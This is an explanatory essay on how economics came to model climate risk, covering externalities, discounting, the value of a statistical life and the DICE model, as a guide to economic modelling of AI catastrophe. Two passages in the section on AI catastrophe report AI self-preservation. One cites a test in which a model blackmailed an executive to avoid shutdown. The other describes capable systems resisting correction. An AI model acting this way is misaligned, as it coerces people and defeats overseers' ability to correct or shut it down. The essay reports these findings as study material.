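# How Economics Took Up Climate Risk and What That Predicts for AI Risk

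## How economists value a large and uncertain harm

Climate economics studies what global warming will cost, what preventing it would cost, and how governments should balance the two. Its main tool is the integrated assessment model, which links a model of the economy to a model of a physical process so that analysts can compare the total costs and benefits of different policies. Since about 2023, a small group of economists has applied much the same methods to the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence. The two subjects share a few ideas, most of which are older than either.

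### Externalities, and whether to answer them with a price or a rule

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's activity that falls on other people and that market prices leave out. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), written for the International Monetary Fund, gives the usual example of a polluting factory. The owner counts the cost of running the plant but not the medical bills of people who live near the smokestack. Since the owner pays only part of the cost, the factory produces too much.

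The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others, and economists still call such a tax Pigouvian. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that polluters and the people they harm can sometimes reach a deal themselves. A landlord might pay a nearby factory to pollute less, then recover the money in higher rents. That works when property rights are clear, bargaining is cheap and both sides know the facts. The atmosphere has no owner and billions of users, so nobody can negotiate such a deal.

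Governments face the same problem internationally. In his Nobel lecture, *Climate change*, Nordhaus (2018) imagines a country that spends $100 on cutting emissions and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, only $20 of it at home. The country loses $80 even though the world as a whole gains $100, so each country waits for the others to pay. AI firms may face a similar trap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Above a certain market size, the firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

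A government can respond to an externality with a price, such as a tax on each tonne of carbon dioxide, or with a rule, such as a limit on total tonnes. The choice matters because officials don't know every cost and harm. If they did, they could get the same result either way. A tax fixes what polluters pay per tonne but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain. The safer choice depends on how fast the harm grows. A tax is safer if each extra tonne does about as much harm as the last, because a small overshoot then does little damage, but a limit is safer if harm climbs steeply beyond some point.

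Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, compared a price on greenhouse gas emissions with a quantity limit and found that the price yields several times the expected net benefit. Stern (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, would instead begin by choosing a ceiling for the stock of gas in the air, because damages rise steeply with that stock and many are irreversible. He would then use a price to stay under it cheaply.

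The case for a rule looks stronger for AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that a Pigouvian tax does not achieve the best outcome, because people disagree about the risk and a regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the system. A trial helps only if the danger appears during the trial and does not spread beyond it.

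### Costs and benefits at the margin

Cost-benefit analysis expresses the good and bad effects of a policy in money and compares the totals. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The winners do not have to pay this compensation, so the test does not account for who gains and who loses. The agency accepts that policy makers need other information for that.

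Economists mostly work at the margin, meaning they value the harm from one more unit at a time. The social cost of carbon is the present value, in money, of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose it is $40. A power company that can avoid a tonne for $10 should do so, and so should a steelmaker that can avoid one for $35, but nobody should spend $60. A tax of $40 a tonne leads companies to make these choices without any official having to know their costs, which is why Nordhaus wants the same carbon price in every sector and every country.

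Stern objects that marginal methods alone cannot settle climate policy, because it is a choice between radically different futures. The harm from the next tonne emitted depends on how many tonnes came before, so the price meant to guide the policy itself depends on the policy. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, extends this concern to extinction. Economists mostly study mistakes from which societies recover. Recessions end and bombed cities are rebuilt, but after extinction there is no next unit of anything to measure.

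### Present value

Today's emissions do harm for decades and centuries, but the cost of avoiding them must be paid now. To compare the two, economists convert future sums into present value, which is the amount that would grow to the future sum if invested today. The discount rate is the yearly rate of growth they assume. A loss of $1 million a century from now has a present value of about $370,000 at 1 per cent a year, and about $7,600 at 5 per cent. Nordhaus reports roughly these rates for the two main schools of thought on climate, so economists who agree on every physical fact can still differ almost fiftyfold on how much it is worth paying now to prevent a harm a century away.

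### Risk and the utility function

When outcomes are uncertain, economists multiply the value of each by its probability and add up the results. They do the sum in utility, a measure of wellbeing, and not in money, because an extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The result is expected utility. The standard formula, which Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies to AI, is

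u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption. The symbol γ (gamma) stands for risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all. Treating income as if people consumed all of it, and starting from an income of 1, the formula gives these gains:

| Income rises | Gain in utility, logarithmic (γ = 1) | Gain in utility, γ = 2 |
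|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| from 2 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| from 4 to 8 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| from 8 without limit | no limit | 0.125 |

The columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column. With logarithmic utility, every doubling is worth the same. With risk aversion of 2, the second doubling is worth half as much as the first, and all the doublings after the third are together worth no more than the third.

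The same number also describes attitudes to gambles. A person with logarithmic utility would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles or halves their income, because the gain and loss in utility cancel. With risk aversion of 2, halving income lowers utility by 1 unit while doubling it adds only 0.5, so the person refuses. They would accept an even chance of doubling their income only if the bad outcome took away less than a third of their income. Risk aversion also affects the discount rate, because richer descendants need an extra dollar less.

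### The value of a statistical life

Economists also need to put a dollar value on deaths. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which is what a person will pay for a small cut in risk divided by the size of the cut.

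American agencies use figures of about this size. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, figures since updated) gives $14.2 million for 2025. EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, based on 26 estimates that range from $1.3 million to $30 million. Most of these estimates come from studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous work. The newest dates from 1991, and the agency admits that the studies may reflect outdated preferences.

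Jones uses the value of life to set the constant in the utility function, ū. If a 40-year-old American has 40 years left and a life valued at $10 million, each year is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. With death assigned a utility of zero, today's consumption set to 1, and risk aversion of 2, a year of life now has a utility of 6 and ū is 7. Because ū is also the ceiling on utility, unlimited wealth would make a living American only one-sixth better off. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling. Much of the disagreement over how much AI risk to accept for the sake of growth comes from which of these two utility functions economists choose.

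Economists use the value of a statistical life to price small changes in the risk of death. The EPA says it does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death, and that its regulations usually change a person's risk by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk values a statistical life at $10 million, but that doesn't mean they have $10 million to pay to avoid certain death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the $10 million figure to a 1 per cent risk of death and gets $100,000 a person, which is already more than a year's output per head.

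The measure was not designed to value the death of everyone. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that using it this way assumes that losing all human life is exactly as bad as the sum of losing each person separately. As a check, Chevalier calculates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the benchmark that Jones suggests. The calculation is rough and probably better evidence about budgets than about what people value, since 60 per cent of American adults in a 2023 survey called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA. The sum of individual lives could also be far too low, because it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Whether to count those people is an ethical question that wage studies cannot settle.

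An uncertain estimate of a harm may still be better than none. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Its new rule on power plant turbines still estimated industry's costs. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, objected that officials can more easily ignore benefits that have no dollar value. Nordhaus likewise prefers including an imperfect value for climate change's harm to health over leaving it out.

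### Inside an integrated assessment model

An integrated assessment model combines these tools. Nordhaus draws the chain as a circle in which economic growth produces emissions, emissions change the climate, the changed climate harms people and nature, and governments respond with policies that alter emissions. Stern breaks the physical part into more steps. People emit gases, which build up into a stock that traps heat. The heat changes the climate, and the changed climate does damage, mostly through water (storms, floods, droughts and rising seas). Each of these links is uncertain, and three of them involve long delays.

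The modeller writes a formula for each link, including a damage function that converts a rise in temperature into a loss of output or welfare. A computer then simulates the economy under different policies and looks for the one with the highest discounted utility. The main merit of this approach is consistent bookkeeping. Carbon emitted in one year is still in the model the next, and a critic who dislikes one assumption can change it and keep the rest. But even a consistent model will give a bad answer if its damage function is poor, however good its physics.

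Models of AI catastrophe use the same chain with different inputs. The activity is the development of more capable AI. A hazard function gives the probability of catastrophe for a given level of safety spending or technical progress. The damage is deaths, and the policy might be slower development or more research on safety. The Australian Treasury lecture includes extinction in the welfare sum by multiplying each future year's utility by a term that equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. Extinction therefore reduces the utility of every later year to zero, whereas a depression lowers it for a few years. Climate modellers can use physics for the middle of the chain, but AI modellers have only sparse evidence and expert judgement.

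### What AI catastrophe means

An AI catastrophe is a disaster caused by advanced AI that kills a large part of humanity or, in the extreme case, all of it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes two ways it could happen. People could use AI to make something like an engineered virus, or a superintelligent system could wipe out humans itself, perhaps without malice. Developers cannot write down everything people care about, so a system may end up pursuing a goal that differs from what they wanted. Holding resources and avoiding being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a capable enough system might resist correction without being hostile.

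The Australian Treasury lecture cites a test by the AI company Anthropic in which a model, working as a company's email agent, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair, and most other leading models did the same most of the time. Because the researchers built the scenario, the result is evidence that such behaviour can occur, but little evidence of how often it would. The lecture also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, so the estimate is not quite a probability of catastrophe in the sense used above, and there is no series of past cases to check it against.

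Economists have been modelling climate change since the 1970s, and the work has tested the limits of every tool described here. Their forecasts, prices and advice to governments are on record. Economic work on AI catastrophe is only a few years old and relies heavily on the same tools, so the profession's handling of climate change may help predict how it will handle AI risk.

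## From neglect to the first climate models

American economists first estimated the cost of a change in climate as part of a study of supersonic airliners. In the early 1970s the Department of Transportation ran the Climatic Impact Assessment Program to find out how a fleet of them would affect the upper atmosphere. A group of economists under Ralph d'Arge estimated what the effects would cost farmers, households and others. They looked mainly at cooling, because scientists expected particles from the exhaust to block some sunlight.

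### A limit on carbon dioxide

Nordhaus turned to warming in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), which he wrote at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna. He asked how cheaply the world could keep atmospheric carbon dioxide below a given limit. He knew of nobody who had tried to answer the harder question of what that limit should be.

Nordhaus's model has two parts. One tracks carbon as it moves between seven reservoirs, including the lower atmosphere, the deep ocean and living things on land. About 40 per cent of the carbon that enters the lower atmosphere is still there after 25 years, and about a tenth stays there permanently. The other part represents an energy market and finds the cheapest mix of fuels for electricity, industry, homes and transport over six periods of 25 years. Nordhaus then added the limit as a constraint and solved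 for the cheapest way to meet it.

Nordhaus settled on a doubling of carbon dioxide as the limit. He reasoned that the climate should stay within its natural range, and that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take it outside anything seen in several hundred thousand years. Based on the estimates he had, a doubling would warm the surface by 0.6 to 2.4°C. Economics Observatory's *How have economists thought about climate change?* (2022) connects the 2°C ceiling in the Paris Agreement of 2015 to this early work. Nordhaus called his way of setting the limit "deeply unsatisfactory" and wasn't sure he had even got the direction right.

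Without controls, carbon dioxide in the model doubles around 2030. The cheapest way to prevent that is to leave emissions uncontrolled until the period centred on 2020 and then cut them sharply. By the period centred on 2045, emissions on this path are 10.7 billion tons of carbon a year, compared with 75.5 billion without controls. Nordhaus concluded that the world still had a comfortable amount of time for research and planning.

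Some of that comfort came from the model's assumptions. The model limits concentration but counts no harm below the limit, so such harm gives no reason to act early. It also discounts goods at 10 per cent a year, which shrinks a cost 50 years away to less than 1 per cent of its size, although the rate of pure time preference is zero. And its energy system can switch fuels at once, whereas Nordhaus thought a real one would need about 25 years even in a crash programme.

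The model's forecasts varied in accuracy. It projected 376 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000, close to the actual figure of about 370. But it projected that the world would emit 36.6 billion tons of carbon a year around 2020, nearly four times what fossil fuels released. While that forecast was too high, Nordhaus's estimate of warming was probably too low. Climate scientists now think that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would most likely cause about 3°C of warming, which is above the top of his range.

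The *American Economic Review* printed the paper 44 years later, as Nordhaus (2019), *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*. Nordhaus had meanwhile continued the work in *Strategies for the Control of Carbon Dioxide* (1977) and in a short article that the same journal published that year among the papers from the profession's annual meeting, but few followed him. A few years later, he reported in *Thinking About Carbon Dioxide* that almost all research had gone into the carbon cycle and the climate. A handful of papers dealt with social effects and the cost of cutting emissions, and nobody had tried to weigh the two against each other. Part of the trouble was that the disciplines didn't understand each other. *Economics in the Air* (1980), an introduction for researchers entering the field, describes joint climate studies in which natural scientists and economists struggled to follow each other's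 methods.

### The Academy report of 1983

Coal made carbon dioxide a political question in the United States. In July 1979 President Carter, facing an energy crisis, proposed spending $88 billion to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald warned that these fuels would release more carbon dioxide than the ones they replaced, and members of Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, use the committee papers to trace what followed. Congress and the White House both wanted the assessment to cover economic and social effects as well as the physics, so the Academy needed social scientists.

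The National Academy of Sciences asked Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist known for work on bargaining and nuclear strategy, to lead a small panel. In the spring of 1980 the panel wrote that carbon dioxide would raise very divisive policy questions, most of which nobody could yet answer, but added, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." Later that year the Academy formed a larger committee under the physicist William Nierenberg, with Schelling and Nordhaus as its two economists. Its 1983 report, *Changing Climate*, recommended no immediate change to American energy policy.

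*Future Paths of Energy and Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, Nordhaus's contribution with Gary Yohe, estimated how fast carbon dioxide would build up and how likely different outcomes were. Earlier studies had offered a single forecast, or a "high" and a "low" scenario with no indication of how likely either was. Nordhaus and Yohe picked ten uncertain quantities, such as population growth and the cost of extracting fossil fuels, and gave each a high, a middle and a low value. They then drew samples of up to 1,000 from the 59,049 possible combinations. They took their ranges largely from the spread of published estimates, then widened some of them by nearly half because experts tend to cluster and understate their uncertainty.

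The median run reached a doubling in 2065, about 35 years later than in the 1975 model. Economists now expected slower growth, and Nordhaus and Yohe also allowed for users to switch away from fossil fuels as prices rose. They put the chance of a doubling at 1 in 4 before 2050 and 1 in 20 before 2035. The largest source of uncertainty was how easily the world could replace fossil fuels with other energy. The total amount of fossil fuel in the ground, which researchers had discussed at length, mattered much less. Nordhaus and Yohe also tested a tax of $10 per ton of coal equivalent and found that it hardly changed concentrations by 2100. They concluded that a carbon tax would have to be high to do much, even if every country imposed it.

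Schelling alone wrote the chapter on what warming would do to societies. It largely repeated the conclusions of his 1980 panel and emphasized people's capacity to adapt. In a later essay on the greenhouse effect for Econlib's encyclopedia, he granted that his expectation of slow and modest change might be wrong. He wrote that the models do not produce surprises, but that an ocean current could flip into a new pattern with sudden and severe results.

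Historians disagree about how the economists affected the report. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that scientists were already moving towards a consensus for action, and that the chairman used the economists' views to play down the scientists' concern. Nierenberg and colleagues reply that the minutes show no such struggle. Some of them are members of the chairman's family, which is a reason for some caution, but their evidence from before the committee met is hard to dismiss. In 1979 a group of physicists known as JASON predicted 2 to 3°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, yet judged that it was the wrong time for far-reaching measures. An EPA report from about 1983 made more alarming projections than the Academy's, and it also concluded that no short-term change in energy policy was possible. Schelling and Nordhaus were therefore giving reasons for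 waiting to people most of whom already intended to wait.

### Models that weigh costs against benefits

In July 1991 the *Economic Journal* published a forum on global warming, with articles by William Cline, Nordhaus and David Pearce. Economics Observatory points out that only Pearce would normally count as an environmental economist. Cline found that the science of the greenhouse effect stood up well, but he objected to the habit of stopping the analysis at a doubling of carbon dioxide. Emissions would continue past that point, so he wanted to look 250 to 300 years ahead.

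Nordhaus reduced the existing models to a few equations and weighed the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided, a comparison he had earlier found missing. He estimated the measurable damage to the United States at about a quarter of 1 per cent of output and raised it to about 1 per cent to cover what he could not measure. Those estimates justified eliminating most chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases that also trap heat, and cutting carbon dioxide by about 2 per cent. In 1992 he published an integrated assessment model called DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy).

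Others were building such models too. Participants at a workshop near Vienna in September 1992 called them a pressing need, and by a second workshop, in October 1993, there were enough to review. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, added the subject to the work of its economics group seventeen years after Nordhaus's first paper.

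### The price of a life in the IPCC report

The new estimates soon caused a public quarrel. For the IPCC's second assessment report, of 1995, a team led by Pearce reviewed studies of what warming would cost. These studies priced deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is lower in poorer countries because people there can pay less to avoid a risk. One study used about $1.5 million per death in rich countries and about $100,000 in the poorest.

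Suppose warming killed 10,000 people in rich countries, each valued at $1.5 million, and 90,000 in the poorest, each valued at $100,000. The loss would be $24 billion, but it would be $150 billion if every death were valued at $1.5 million. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, led the protest against the unequal values, and the Indian government also objected. Pearce and his colleagues refused to change the chapter. They said the figures measured what people would pay to reduce a risk, not what a person is worth. The government delegates who approved the report's summary recorded in it that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

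Pearce's defence works well enough when a country decides how much of its own money to spend on its own citizens' safety. It is much weaker when people in rich countries harm people in poor ones, because what the victims could afford to pay for protection is then irrelevant. Some of the same economists later worked through a solution based on expected utility. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth fifteen times as much to someone with a fifteenth of the income. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, weighting dollars this way makes every death count equally.

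### What economists asked for

Economists agreed more readily on policy than on damage. In 1997 Kenneth Arrow, Dale Jorgenson, Paul Krugman, Nordhaus and Robert Solow drafted a statement that more than 2,000 economists signed. They said that the risks of climate change justified preventive steps, and that the United States could slow climate change without harming living standards. They recommended carbon taxes or auctioned permits, with the revenue used to reduce the deficit or lower other taxes.

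A second statement, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2019, was more detailed. The signers wanted a carbon tax that rises every year to replace less efficient regulations. The government would return the revenue to citizens in equal payments and charge for the carbon in imports. The first signers included 27 Nobel laureates and every living former chair of the Federal Reserve, and more than 3,500 American economists eventually joined them.

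Neither statement named a rate for the tax, the number economists disagreed about most. The United States still has no national carbon tax. In *Economists and the climate*, Sterner, Ewald and Sterner (2024) think the profession was right to insist on a carbon price, the importance of which they think other disciplines underrate. But they also think economists may have oversimplified and exaggerated the message, and so kept more sophisticated advice from being heard on how to design policy when several markets fail at once and voters resist.

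### Counting the articles

Far fewer economists had done research on climate change than had signed a statement about it. In *Why are economists letting down the world on climate change?*, Oswald and Stern counted the climate articles in nine general economics journals in August 2019. They searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "climate", "carbon" or "warming", then removed irrelevant results by hand, such as articles on the climate of industrial relations and "warm-glow" altruism. This left 57 articles out of about 77,000, or roughly one in 1,350. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the most cited journal in the field, had none.

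Economics Observatory repeated the search in September 2021 and found 141.

| Journal | Oswald and Stern, August 2019 | Economics Observatory, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Review* | 19 | 65 |
| *Economic Journal* | 9 | 22 |
| *Journal of Political Economy* | 9 | 14 |
| *Journal of the European Economic Association* | 8 | 11 |
| *Economica* | 4 | 9 |
| *Review of Economic Studies* | 3 | 10 |
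| *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* | 3 | 7 |
| *Econometrica* | 2 | 2 |
| *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 57 | 141 |

Much of the increase probably comes from the method. The second search included conference papers, which Oswald and Stern had left out, and there is no mention of sorting its results by hand. Even without the *American Economic Review*, where conference papers matter most, the total doubles from 38 to 76, and these journals are unlikely to have published as much on climate in two years as in all the decades before. The gap has narrowed, but the two totals can't show how quickly. The change at the *Quarterly Journal* is clearer, since its one new entry, Joseph Shapiro's 2021 article, was apparently its first on climate change.

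The original count is somewhat low. To get a picture of standard research, Oswald and Stern excluded presidential addresses, comments and special issues as well as conference papers. Nordhaus's 1977 article was a conference paper, so the count omits one of the field's founding works. A search for three words can also miss an article on, say, drought and farm incomes. Martin Weitzman's influential 2009 paper on catastrophic warming appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, which isn't one of the nine journals. The 77,000 articles probably include many from before economists had heard of global warming, since several of these journals date from the nineteenth century. But even five times as many climate articles would make up less than half of 1 per cent of the total.

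Environmental economists did not neglect climate change. Economics Observatory found 1,595 climate articles in three specialist journals. Three-quarters of them were in *Ecological Economics*, which belongs to a related but distinct field, but the two journals of environmental economics proper still published 398. Sterner and colleagues likewise distinguish environmental economists, who have been very engaged, from mainstream economists, whose interest has been moderate.

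### Why so few economists worked on it

Oswald and Stern suspect that the profession is stuck in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone. Academics need to please referees to get published. If few economists write about climate, a newcomer has few sympathetic referees and few published examples to follow, and so writes about something else. Oswald and Stern want journal editors and senior professors to break the pattern.

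Two years later, Pestel and Oswald (2021) tested the idea in *Why Do Relatively Few Economists Work on Climate Change?* by surveying the network of the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA) in Bonn. They emailed 1,754 economists in October 2021 and got 281 replies, a response rate of 16 per cent. Of those who replied, 91 per cent were concerned or very concerned about climate change, yet 72 per cent had never done research related to it. The invitation mentioned the topic, and people interested in it were probably more likely to answer, so Pestel and Oswald regard the 28 per cent who had done such research as an extreme upper bound on the true share.

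The 203 economists who had not worked on climate then said which reasons applied to them:

| Reason | Share who said it applied |
|---|---|
| Not enough time or resources | about 80% |
| Other | 54% |
| No interest in the topic | 23% |
| Little potential for publication | 12% |
| Discouragement from employer | 6.7% |
| No social or policy impact | under 4% |

This appears to count against the theory about journals, since only one in eight blamed their chances of publication, and more than 60 per cent of those who did work on climate gave publication potential as a reason. But "not enough time" explains very little, because about two-thirds of the respondents were associate or full professors, who can mostly choose their topics. A professor with no time for climate has decided that other work comes first, and journals may well influence that decision without the professor noticing. "Resources"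 could also mean money or data, which the questionnaire did not separate. Pestel and Oswald themselves call the Nash equilibrium an unproven conjecture.

Comments at the end of the survey suggest a more ordinary explanation. Respondents felt they lacked expertise and would have to do a lot of work up front to learn a new field. Most were labour economists, who could reasonably think others were better placed to do the work. This habit of leaving a subject to specialists can persist without hostile referees, and it fits both the IZA answers and the crowded field journals. It doesn't explain why climate stayed a specialism for so long when so many economists thought it important.

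A shortage of data explains some of the delay. In 1975 Nordhaus had almost no data with which to estimate damage, and labour economists in particular like questions they can answer with evidence from the past. That explanation is weaker now that researchers have used weather records to study crime across the United States over 30 years, and Richard Hornbeck has used the Dust Bowl of the 1930s to study how local economies adapt to an environmental disaster. Heat also affects workers' health and children's learning, both standard topics in labour economics.

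The evidence for a fourth explanation, that economists look down on environmental economics, is thinner. Low standing could explain the split between general and specialist journals, but so could ordinary specialisation, and the IZA survey did not ask about prestige. Other fields have such gaps too. Oswald and Stern cite a search by Amanda Goodall and Oswald of the 50 journals that the *Financial Times' uses to rank business schools, which found that 11 of 47,000 articles since 2000 were on species decline and biodiversity.

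### Whether economists held back climate policy

Oreskes and Stern came close to blaming economists for governments' neglect of climate change, which is a more serious charge than saying economists neglected it themselves. In the *New York Times* in October 2019, they linked the weak response of world leaders to failures of economic analysis. Robert Stavins, an environmental economist at Harvard, replied in a letter that this was "giving entirely too much credit to the influence of economists".

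Stavins offered other explanations. Countries would rather free-ride on each other's cuts. Elected politicians find climate policy hard to sell because it costs money now and brings benefits much later. The costs also fall on particular groups, who notice them, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone. He also complained that Oreskes and Stern had overlooked Weitzman's work on catastrophic outcomes and Nordhaus's fundamental analyses, and so were criticising the profession for ignoring things it had studied.

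What happened to the two public statements supports Stavins. If economists had the influence their critics suppose, the United States would probably have had a carbon tax for decades. Critics can still make the narrower charge that cautious forecasts and low damage estimates gave a respectable excuse to governments that preferred to wait. But that preference often came before the economists' work. In April 1980 Frank Press, the White House science adviser, complained about a draft government report on carbon dioxide because the hazards were "so speculative and uncertain". No economist had yet weighed the damage from carbon dioxide against the cost of preventing it.

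## The case for gradual climate policy

The optimal policy in Nordhaus's DICE model starts with modest cuts in emissions and deepens them over time. This is different from waiting, and in his Nobel lecture Nordhaus argued that every country should put a price on carbon as soon as possible and then keep raising it, so that people would have time to adapt.

### Why start modestly

Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, treats the climate as a kind of capital. People can consume less today to build a factory or to cut emissions, and either investment lets someone consume more later. Cutting emissions therefore has to compete with other uses of the money. Nordhaus (2016), in *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change*, assumes that investments earn about 4¼ per cent a year after inflation. At that rate, a dollar spent on cutting emissions has to prevent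 at least $8 of damage 50 years from now to be the better investment. Economists have argued about this rate more than about almost anything else in the model.

Cutting emissions also gets cheaper over time. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) estimates that eliminating net emissions would have cost 11 per cent of world output in 2020 but will cost 2.7 per cent in 2100, because clean technology improves and the economy needs less carbon per dollar of output. Power plants and factories last for decades, and replacing one when it wears out costs less than scrapping it early. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that avoiding a tonne in 2040 lowers the temperature in 2150 almost as much as avoiding a tonne today.

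Future people will probably be richer, too. Nordhaus projected in 2016 that income per person would grow by 1.9 per cent a year until 2100, which would make the average person about five times as rich as in 2015. Barrage and Nordhaus expect climate change to take 4.4 per cent of output in 2100 under current policies. The average person would still be more than four times as rich after that loss, so an expensive policy today would make poorer people pay to benefit richer ones. This argument is weaker for the people most at risk, because Nordhaus expects the worst damage in poor and tropical countries, and a world average doesn't show how rich people there will be.

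### DICE step by step

DICE treats the world as one economy and moves forward in five-year steps. The equations below are slightly simplified from the 2023 version. Several coefficients come from an earlier draft, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*.

The first equation gives gross output, Y, before any loss from warming or spending on climate policy:

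Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is the capital stock, L is population and A is productivity. The model takes forecasts of population and productivity as inputs, so within it neither warming nor climate policy can change how fast technology improves.

Producing this output releases carbon dioxide:

E = σ × Y × (1 − μ)

Here σ (sigma) is the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output when nobody tries to limit emissions, and it falls by 1.5 per cent a year at first. The control rate, μ (mu), is the share of emissions that policy eliminates, so it is 0 with no policy and 1 when net emissions reach zero.

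Some of this carbon dioxide stays in the air, where it traps heat:

F = 3.93 × log₂(M / M₁₇₆₅) + the effect of other gases

M is the amount of carbon in the atmosphere, M₁₇₆₅ is the amount in 1765, and F is the extra heat in watts per square metre. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of carbon adds the same amount of heat, enough to warm the surface by 3°C in the long run. About 1.7°C of that warming happens within a couple of decades, as the upper ocean warms. The remaining 1.3°C takes centuries because the deep ocean warms slowly.

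The damage function then turns warming, T, into the share of output lost:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that warming reduces economic output by 1.4 per cent at 2°C, 3.1 per cent at 3°C and 7 per cent at 4.5°C. They fitted their damage curve to published studies and added allowances for tipping points and for harms the studies leave out. They warn against using the curve for warming above 4°C.

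Cutting emissions costs money as well. In 2020 the share of output it takes is

Λ = 0.109 × μ^2.6

The exponent makes each further cut in emissions more expensive than the last. Eliminating a tenth of emissions costs about 0.03 per cent of output, eliminating half costs 1.8 per cent, and eliminating all of them costs 10.9 per cent. A government that wants to avoid one period's worth of emissions could eliminate everything in one period, for 10.9 per cent of a period's output, or half in each of two periods, for a total of 3.6 per cent. Spreading cuts over time therefore costs less, even if technology never improves.

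After both losses, the world has (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y left to consume or invest. What it invests adds to the capital stock of the next period. What it consumes counts towards welfare:

W = the sum over all periods of L × [c^(1−φ) / (1−φ)] × Π

Consumption per person is c. The exponent φ (phi) works like γ in the earlier utility formula, but Barrage and Nordhaus use it to compare richer and poorer generations rather than to describe attitudes to gambles. The discount factor, Π, shrinks over time. A computer searches for the savings rate and control rate in each period that together maximize W.

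In recent versions of DICE, the control rate, which is the share of emissions eliminated, can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years. In the 2023 draft, the best path, the path that keeps warming below 2°C and the best path with a discount rate of only 1 per cent all eliminate 24 per cent of emissions by 2030, because all three move as fast as the model allows. By 2050, their control rates are 40, 58 and 72 per cent respectively. Gradual and strict policies in these versions therefore differ mainly in what governments do after the first decade.

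### Why the best tax equals the social cost of carbon

Nordhaus came across the optimal carbon tax by accident. When a computer solves an optimisation problem, it also produces a "shadow price" for each limit, which is how much the optimised total would change if the limit moved by one unit. Nordhaus remembers puzzling over these numbers on the first printout from the 1975 model. By 1977 he had recognised them as carbon taxes. In DICE, the shadow price of emissions is the present value of the consumption people lose because of one more tonne, which is the social cost of carbon.

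An example shows why the tax should equal this cost. A factory emits 1,000 tonnes a year, and each tonne does $50 of harm. The factory can eliminate the first 300 tonnes for $20 each by repairing its boilers, the next 300 for $45 each by changing fuel, and another 200 for $70 each by replacing its furnaces. The last 200 would cost $150 each. The owner makes every cut that costs less than the tax.

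| Tax per tonne | Tonnes cut | Cost of the cuts | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 300 | $6,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 |
| $50 | 600 | $19,500 | $30,000 | $10,500 |
| $100 | 800 | $33,500 | $40,000 | $6,500 |

With a tax of $30, the factory keeps burning the old fuel even though switching would cost $45 a tonne and prevent $50 of harm. With a tax of $100, it spends $70 a tonne on furnaces to prevent the same $50 of harm. Only the $50 tax leads the owner to make every cut worth making and no others. The table leaves out the tax the factory pays on its remaining emissions because the government can return that money to the public.

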